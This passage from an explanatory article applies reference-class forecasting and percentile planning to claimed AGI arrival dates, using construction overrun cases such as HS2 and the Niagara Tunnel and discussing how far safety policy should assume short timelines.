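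The investor and the safety planner can both use the same mix of nuclear projects and discoveries for Musk's claim. They then agree on the probabilities, but the investor plans for March 2030 and the safety planner for March 2028.

Someone who worries about early arrival can't rely on a record of construction delays, which puts the planner's date later than the one Musk promised. The date comes from a class in which 93 percent of projects were late, so the mix allows only a 9 percent chance that the AI arrives on time. That may be too low for a claim that any laboratory could fulfil, in a field where most recent panels have underestimated progress. If the planner gives a 15 percent weight to another class in which everything arrives by the promised date, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 rises to 23 percent (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.094), and the 20th percentile falls before Musk's deadline.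 The investor's 80 percent date moves by less than three months, to December 2029.

Investors can also work backwards from the date they need. The servers in the earlier example break even if AGI is earning money by the end of April 2029. If the AI that Musk describes counts as AGI, the original mix gives about a 65 percent chance that it will exist by then. If customers take a year to adopt it, however, the deadline moves up to the end of April 2028, and the chance falls to about 29 percent. An investor who looked only at the median of October 2028 would miss this risk, because that date is six months before the break-even date.

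Construction managers use several percentiles on a single project. Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe an arrangement in which the contractors' reserve covers about 30 percent of outcomes, the project manager's covers half, and the funder's covers 80 percent. This keeps pressure on the contractors without leaving the funder exposed. For High Speed 2, a British railway, decision makers asked for estimates they could be 95 percent sure of.

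A high percentile gives no protection if the distribution is too narrow. The builders of the Niagara Tunnel in Canada used their own analysis of the project's risks to calculate that an extra 36 weeks in the tunnelling contract would make them 90 percent certain of finishing on time. The boring machine advanced about 6 metres a day instead of 15, and the tunnel opened 42 months late.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than developing the means to test for it earlier than necessary. They also give the case against taking this too far. Money spent on a distant danger isn't available for present ones, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. The harm done by caution is also harder to see, since nobody can count the inventions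 that researchers never pursued. If the possible catastrophe is bad enough, the formula gives a percentile close to zero, which would justify almost any precaution.

They favour measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as expertise in testing AI systems, and agreeing in advance on what evidence would change the plan. One trigger they suggest is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated in August that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development, about half that share.
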